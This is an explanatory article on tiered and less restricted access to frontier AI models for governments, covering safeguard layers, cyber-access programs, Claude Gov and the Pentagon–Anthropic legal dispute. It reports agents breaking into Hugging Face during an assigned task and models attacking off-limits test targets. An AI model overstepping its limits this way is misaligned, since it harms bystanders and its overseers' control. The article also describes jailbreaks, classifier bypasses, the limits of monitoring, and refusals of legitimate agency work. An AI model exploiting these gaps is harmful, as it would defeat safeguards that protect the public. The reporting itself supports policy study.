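# Should governments get less restricted frontier AI models than the public?

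## What restricts a model, and what it means to lift a restriction

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to the public but limit how people can use them, because a model that can repair software can usually attack it too. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits a harmful use of this kind. Governments also buy these models, and some want versions with fewer safeguards. A less restricted model is one that a company offers to some users with one or more safeguards weakened or removed. Tiered access is the practice of giving different groups different safeguards or capabilities, according to who they are and what they need.

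### One request, layer by layer

In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user links to a published flaw in website software and asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break into a system. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server. A defender has good reason to ask for an exploit, since trying the attack on their own machine is a direct way to check whether a repair has worked, but an attacker would word the request the same way.

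Before typing anything, the user has agreed to a usage policy, the company's written rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids exploiting a flaw in a system without the owner's permission, but allows people to test systems that they own or have permission to test. Whether the request breaks the rules therefore depends on whether the user owns the system or has permission to test it, and the request doesn't include that information. The policy gives the company grounds to act once it learns of a breach, but doesn't block anything by itself.

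Account checks provide some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the safeguards on security work for users who pass its checks. Individuals must show a photo ID, and organisations must also give their registration details. The middle of the program's three tiers covers exploit development and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 approved users in each. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, public work or a redacted report of an internal test. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier.

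Another restriction is the classifier, a separate, smaller program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. For its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited. Exploit development counts as high-risk dual use because both security professionals and criminals do it every day. Anthropic chose to block it on Fable 5 until the company had better ways to limit such work to "known good actors". It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer real attacks. At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

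A request that gets past the classifier may still fail because of refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. In OpenAI's demonstration, the ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit and offered a scanner and detection rules instead. With the filters relaxed for a vetted defender, it wrote the code, and a more permissive version also ran the attack against a test server.

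Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Justin Hendrix in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026) why both layers are used. The classifier is harder to trick because it is much cruder than the model, which can weigh a request more intelligently but is easier to persuade. Stamos also said that Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 to refuse offensive work. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both accounts can be true if "underlying" refers to the model before its last stage of training. Whether a refusal is trained in matters in practice because a company can turn off a filter for one customer by changing a setting, but has to train the model further to remove a trained refusal.

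If the model does write the exploit, the company can still find out afterwards. Monitoring picks up patterns across requests, such as an attack split into innocent-looking pieces. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days for this purpose. If it suspects a breach of its rules, it can warn the user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it.

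The power to suspend access to a model can affect all its users, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the US government responded on 12 June with export controls barring foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

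None of these layers is completely secure. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, the unusual prompts that get round safeguards. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Safeguards mostly make certain work slow, costly and likely to attract notice. A government that gets a less restricted model avoids these obstacles, but it may not gain any new abilities.

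### Five meanings of "less restricted"

A company can loosen any one of these layers without changing the others, and it can also choose who gets a model. So "less restricted" may mean a contract that permits more uses, a model trained to refuse less, weaker filters, no monitoring by the company, or earlier and exclusive access to a more capable model.

Permission in a contract changes what the customer may do with a model but doesn't change the model itself. The military's terms for Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users, are an example. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce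 either limit. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to replace them with "any lawful use", a term that lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the company's usage policy.

Training a model to refuse less changes its behaviour regardless of what the contract permits. Permissive variants refuse less in a chosen field, such as cybersecurity or classified material. OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more willing, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A helpful-only model follows instructions and has had no refusal training. Government safety testers probably come closest to receiving one. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently give its testing centre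 models with "reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean missing filters, missing refusal training or both.

One way to lift a restriction is to turn down the filters between the user and the model. For example, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed, in its deal with the Pentagon, to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own.

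Permission to use a model can also broaden while its filters tighten. The contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to some stated limits, but OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers itself and supplies no "guardrails off" model. If so, the department has broad permission and a model that still has filters. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it narrower permission and no company filter that could block its requests.

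Giving up the company's monitoring is a separate concession. Claude Gov has a tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the tool cannot interrupt the model. Security firms in Anthropic's commercial programme, by contrast, generally have to let the company store their data. Monitoring is the safeguard meant to catch misuse that unfolds over many requests, but it is the hardest one to keep in classified work, because an agency that works with secrets can hardly let a private supplier read its prompts.

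Earlier or exclusive access to a model does not have to involve weaker safeguards. Even with every filter in place, a model gives its holder an advantage while nobody else has one as good. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It has since promised designated US government partners expanded access to important new models before their release.

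### What a company can take back

A company's ability to restore restrictions it has lifted depends on where the model's weights are stored. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. As long as the company serves the model from machines it controls, it can restore most restrictions remotely. It can turn a filter back on, replace a permissive variant with the ordinary one, resume monitoring or close the account.

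Once the weights run on a government's own machines, those options disappear. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has run since 2025 on a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The company can still end a contract or sue, but the model goes on working in the meantime. The company can also offer a safer successor, but can't install it without the government's agreement.

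A developer may have no control over its model even when the model runs in a commercial data centre. As Stamos understands it, US agencies use Anthropic's models on Amazon's hardware, including a top-secret cloud. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after it goes live on the department's systems. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, and has to train a complete replacement. OpenAI's military agreement is also for the cloud, but the company says it keeps its own filters running there. The developer's control depends on who operates the system and whether the developer still has a connection to it.

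Some effects of giving a government agency access to a model remain after the company withdraws that access. An agency that has used the model to find a hundred flaws in foreign software still knows about them after it loses access.

Military buyers have their own reason to want the connection cut. In a March 2026 memorandum, a senior Department of War official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic had no such access. The worry is still reasonable in general, because a supplier with a switch for stopping abuse could also use it to stop a legitimate operation, as could an intruder who gained control of it.

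### Which part of government is asking

Safety evaluators want safeguards removed so that they can measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. A test run through a filter mainly shows how well the filter works. NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its task is to produce findings about a model, so it needs access only for testing.

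Cyber defenders work on systems that belong to their own government or whose owners have agreed. They can therefore work under the ordinary rule requiring the owner's permission, and much of their work needs no special version of a model. The government of Alberta, Canada, for example, has used Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its systems. Red teams, however, run into the filters because they have to carry out the attack.

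The rule about permission does not work for the armed forces, since no enemy consents to an attack on its network. Authority for such an attack has to come from law and the chain of command, and a company cannot easily check either. Intelligence agencies pose the same problem and are more secretive. A tool for analysing foreign communications can also search those of a country's own citizens. OpenAI says its agreement excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new contract.

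Police forces use their powers mainly on people in their own country. Anthropic's published policy bars customers from using its models to decide whom to investigate, charge or arrest, or for facial recognition or predictive policing. Police may use the models for legal research. The company says it may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers, based on their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

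The main problem for civil departments is filters that block legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This kind of problem justifies a narrow exception in one field, but not handing over the model's weights or ending monitoring.

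### The encryption precedent and the question

Governments have argued with technology companies about built-in limits before, over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. A backdoor is a way around that protection that a designer builds in or an intruder plants. The crypto wars, which peaked in the United States in the 1990s, are a long dispute over whether the state should have a guaranteed way to read encrypted data. Officials said that without it, police and intelligence agencies would lose the ability to monitor criminals and foreign enemies. Opponents replied that any such access would weaken everyone's security and invite abuse.

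"Should governments get less restricted models?" is too broad a question to answer. It covers both a laboratory that tests an unreleased model for a few weeks alongside the developer's engineers and a police force that runs a permissive variant on its own servers without outside oversight. A usable version has to specify the user, the safeguard to be lifted, and the supervisor, which might be the company, a court, a legislature or an independent inspector. If the weights run on the government's own machines and the company cannot see the prompts, the company cannot supervise how the model is used, so one of the others has to.

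## Special versions and permissions that governments already have

Governments already have several ways to avoid the limits that apply to the public. A company can write an exception into a contract, build a model for classified work, give safety testers a model without its usual safeguards, or relax the filters for anyone who passes an identity check. Some of these leave the model unchanged, and others remove most of its refusals.

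### Exceptions written into contracts

In June 2024, Anthropic put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon's cloud marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. Its usage policy did not allow foreign intelligence analysis, so the company wrote contractual exceptions for selected agencies. Its examples of permitted uses were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Few people would object to those uses, but the permission covers "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" in general, which could include sorting through an ally's intercepted cables.

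Anthropic still banned disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, part of its scheme for matching precautions to a model's dangers, so a more dangerous model would have needed a new decision.

If training has made a model wary of secret documents, it will go on refusing to summarise them whatever the contract allows.

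Anthropic's usage policy now has a general clause that lets the company adjust restrictions for government customers. The clause isn't limited to the United States or to intelligence work, and it doesn't rule out any use in advance. Without a contract that adjusts the restrictions, customers may not use the models for weapons design, targeting, battlefield management, tracking people without their consent or identifying material for a government to censor.

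The public policy is therefore a poor guide to what a particular agency may do. The military terms disclosed in Anthropic's court case allowed offensive cyber operations, whereas the 2024 exceptions had kept the ban on malicious ones. A lawful military attack may not count as "malicious", so the two don't necessarily conflict, but the permissions have clearly widened. OpenAI and Google have since agreed to even broader military terms. Police forces have had less success in getting wider permissions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report by the news site Semafor that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's rules.

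### Claude Gov and secret work

In June 2025, a year after the first exceptions, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers who work in classified environments. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. The models are less restricted mainly in that they refuse less when handling classified information. Caution about documents marked secret makes sense in a public model, because the user may have no right to hold them. But an analyst with the proper clearance reads such documents all day, and the same caution would keep the model from helping with that work.

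Anthropic also advertised better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, stronger command of languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. None of these improvements requires weaker safeguards. A government's model could be excellent at a rare dialect and still refuse as often as the public one, so a request for a "national security version" is not necessarily a request for fewer limits.

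It is hard to tell how much Anthropic loosened the restrictions, because the announcement gives no refusal rates. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. That is reassuring about the effort put into testing, but the same tests can produce different results for different models, and Claude Gov is meant to behave differently. Since Anthropic cannot see the prompts, it also has to trust the customer to keep to the limits in the contract.

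Intelligence agencies also use models other than Claude Gov. In June 2026 the trade publication Nextgov/FCW reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 amid a supply chain dispute involving Anthropic. Shortly afterwards, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company expected to reactivate Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with the Commerce Department's permission. An agency can evidently lose a special arrangement for reasons unrelated to how it used the model.

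### Models for safety testers

Safety testers can get the least restricted models, though only for a narrow purpose. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, they cover testing before release, assessment after release and joint research. They replace earlier agreements, which the parties renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. They also allow testing in classified environments, where a developer probably cannot monitor every prompt the way it could on its own servers.

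Testing models without their usual safeguards shows their "unmitigated capabilities" (Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*), and so how much it would matter if the safeguards failed. Participation is voluntary, so CAISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. It didn't need permission to test DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it lagged on accuracy, security and cost.

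The agreements are for evaluation and research, and an agency that wanted to use the same model in an operation would presumably need a separate contract. In practice, evaluation and operations are not fully separate. Evaluators from across government may take part, and a group of national security experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, that finding is also useful to any agency that breaks into such systems, though the agency would still need a model that would not refuse the task.

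A few weeks after the CAISI announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models for national security risks. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the order allows up to a month of testing before public release and that participation is again voluntary. During testing, government testers can use a model the public does not yet have.

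The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement through its AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's account describes early access and does not mention weaker safeguards. Testers need access to models both with and without safeguards. The institute's later search for a jailbreak in Fable 5 must have used a model with safeguards, because a jailbreak is a way around them.

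### Access by verified identity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which relaxes safeguards for security work, is open to users outside government. In May 2026 it had three levels. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with filters that blocked less of their work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix had worked. Defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, got a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

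In OpenAI's demonstration, the version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit that the ordinary model had refused. It declined a second prompt to try the exploit on a live website and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the second prompt, built the attack and tried it on a local test service.

The second prompt included a web address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. OpenAI relied on what it knew about the account holder and on the account holder's honesty about the target. Vetted defenders still could not use the middle level to steal passwords, hide from detection, keep access to a system after breaking in, deploy malicious software or attack third parties.

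In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

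Turning off the filters made almost no difference for this kind of request, because the model still refused. Nearly all of the change came from training. The test is OpenAI's own and focuses on the most aggressive work. The filters did obstruct routine defence, and OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. But an agency that wants a model for attack and negotiates only the removal of the filters could get one that still refuses nearly everything it asks.

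A model that was more willing to help was also not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. On a harder test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, Sol did best within the standard limit on the number of steps.

The next version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November 2026 and may have changed that. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it does better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at most security work, including tasks that Astra does not refuse. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was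 stronger. If OpenAI is right, approved users now get extra ability as well as fewer refusals, and unequal access matters more than it did in May.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that its user has authorised. In July 2026, agents in the company's own test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on an assigned task. The new safety test gives the model a difficult assignment and includes easy targets that it must leave alone. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in no runs once OpenAI added safety instructions. These safeguards protect bystanders from a model that exceeds its instructions, but not from a user who authorises an attack on the wrong target, which is the more serious worry with a government.

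### What verified users give up

Users must accept closer supervision in exchange for relaxed filters. By August, Daybreak users had to pass identity checks, declare that their work was legal and accept monitoring, and from September individual users also needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI added further identity and monitoring requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the same exchange in Anthropic's verification programme, where security specialists accept more surveillance of their activity in return for models without filters.

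In autumn 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Users objected that this could train a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. A private security firm might accept that assurance, but an intelligence agency probably would not. Claude Gov, by contrast, has fewer refusals and no monitoring by Anthropic.

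### Governments in the same queue

Government security teams go through these schemes alongside private firms. Every tier of Anthropic's verification programme has included its most capable models since October 2026, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector teams on Amazon's government cloud, but they have to apply through the same programme. The difference for government teams is the hosting, which US citizens run and which can hold data covered by American arms-export rules.

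Even the intelligence agencies have used a programme that mainly served companies. An unnamed official told Finley that the agencies had tested Mythos on sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for defenders of important software. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the scheme's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of the verification programme (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Google had similarly released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September.

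A lot of government work doesn't need these special terms. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 became available to US agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, which has the security approval that the federal government requires of cloud services. That approval covers how safely the service handles government data, not which requests the model will fulfill.

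Verified access is also the most visible route for governments outside the United States, because Claude Gov is only for American customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) lists OpenAI partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. It also reports that security vendors may now build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, so a ministry could benefit from relaxed filters through a contractor without its own account. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* also covers overseas organisations.

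Governments can therefore often get fewer restrictions for defensive work on the same terms as banks or hospitals. They get special treatment when the work involves secrecy, intelligence, military operations or tests of unreleased models. The table compares the arrangements by the five meanings of "less restricted".

| Arrangement | Contract permits more uses | Model trained to refuse less | Weaker filters | No company monitoring | Earlier or exclusive access |
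|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract exceptions | Yes, at first for foreign intelligence analysis | No | No | No change | No |
| Claude Gov | Yes, under the customer's contract | Yes, on classified material | Yes, no company filter can block a request | Yes | Exclusive to US national security customers |
| Government safety testers | For testing and research only | Possibly, at CAISI | Frequently, at CAISI | Probably, in classified tests | Yes, before release, in both the US and the UK |
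| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak | No, authorised security work only | Yes, in Daybreak Red | Yes | No, monitoring increases | Yes, for selected users, public or private |

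## The dispute over "any lawful use"

Until 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves which limits to lift for the US military. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January that year, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, asked for models free of usage-policy constraints and told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

A term like this changes what the department is permitted to do with the model but leaves the model itself unchanged. The department and Anthropic had been arguing about permissions since the previous autumn.

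### Anthropic's two refusals

The dispute began when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

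Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. A better model could remove that objection. The objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a problem that a better model would make worse.

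The two sides also disagreed about who would decide in a hard case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions, and an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. The court treated it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

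On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, even though the first treated Anthropic as a danger.

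Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

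### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to actions under them go to different courts. Anthropic challenged his use of the first, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The second was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under it.

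In San Francisco on 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, calling it "Orwellian" and a classic case of illegal retaliation for speech, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). California Insider's *Pentagon Appeals After Judge Blocks Designation of Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that a week later the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

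The company did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the designation under the 2018 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than the harm of having judges manage how the military gets AI during a conflict. As MeriTalk explained, the ruling left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

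Lin gave her final ruling in San Francisco on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could change a model after it was deployed, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond what section 3252 allowed and had no reasonable basis. She wrote that the department could still choose whichever supplier it liked. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

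Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two rulings conflict less on the law than they seem to, because they apply different statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The wording of section 3252 is hard to apply to an American supplier that states its terms openly, and that of the 2018 act is easier.

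The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) used that latitude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains that Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the same words as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary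 when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that it acted because contract negotiations had failed. According to Katsas's timeline, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks broke down.

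The timeline is good evidence that the refusal, more than the advocacy, led the department to drop Claude, but it doesn't explain the scale of the response. A department that only wanted a supplier with better terms had no need to stop its contractors from using Claude for their own accounting or marketing. Lin was considering that wider ban, while the appeals court was reviewing Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

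The judges also considered different dangers. Lin looked for a remote switch and found none. Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had raised a question about that use with a software vendor. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but Katsas thought the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

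Katsas is right that trained refusals can disrupt an operation without anyone at the company intervening, although the department tests each new model before use and can look for them. But the same reasoning would apply to any supplier whose model sometimes refuses, and more strongly to OpenAI, which says it runs live filters on the military's requests. The department has not treated OpenAI as a risk, so the law as Katsas reads it gives the Secretary wide discretion over which suppliers to exclude.

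The department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the September ruling covers that decision too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, and the court had not answered by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

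### Three contracts compared

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The wording of those lines differs greatly between the contracts.

Anthropic's military terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" outright. The first version of OpenAI's clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws, orders and directives. That clause seems to have forbidden nothing that the list did not already forbid. On 2 March the parties added a clause that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies.

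The new clause is broader than Anthropic's because it is not limited to mass surveillance, but it is also narrower because it covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who searches foreign messages and accidentally collects thousands of Americans' messages probably hasn't violated it. Anthropic had warned about this kind of unintended collection.

On weapons, Anthropic again had a plain prohibition. OpenAI's contract states that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause would no longer apply if the policy dropped that requirement and no law imposed it. OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need it on an "edge" device, such as a computer inside a drone. This is a real barrier for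 a weapon that has to work without a connection, but one with a dependable data link could in principle take its orders from the cloud, so the contract's wording still matters.

OpenAI also says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published text clearly supports this in only one place, a sentence about testing that cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. OpenAI has published only excerpts, so other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes would apply.

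The contracts differ most over who controls the filters. Anthropic had no filter that could intervene and couldn't see the prompts, so it depended on the department's word. OpenAI runs its own filters, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and says it can check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". That seems too harsh for weapons, where the cloud restriction provides some protection. It is fairer for surveillance, because a filter can detect a request to match names against phone records but can't determine whether the analyst has legal authority to make it.

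Google's contract reportedly obliges the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so Google maintains the filters but the department has a large say in how strict they are. Google at least learns which safeguards its customer wants loosened, which Anthropic would have had no way of learning. Only press accounts describe the terms, so their wording can't be compared closely with the other two.

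### Rules for all suppliers

The government has also tried to write general rules so that it does not have to fight each company separately. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies.

This went further than "any lawful use" because it covered the model's behaviour as well as the customer's rights. A supplier can grant permission by signing a document, but to remove refusals it would have to work out which ones came from company policy and probably train a separate version for the government. In OpenAI's tests of its cybersecurity models, switching off the filters alone barely changed how many advanced requests the model carried out, which suggests that much depends on training. The agency dropped the prohibition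 in June. A civil agency whose model refuses legitimate work can still ask the supplier to fix it, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did.

On 5 June, Trump signed more lasting rules for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each one to the president's advisers on science and national security within 30 days.

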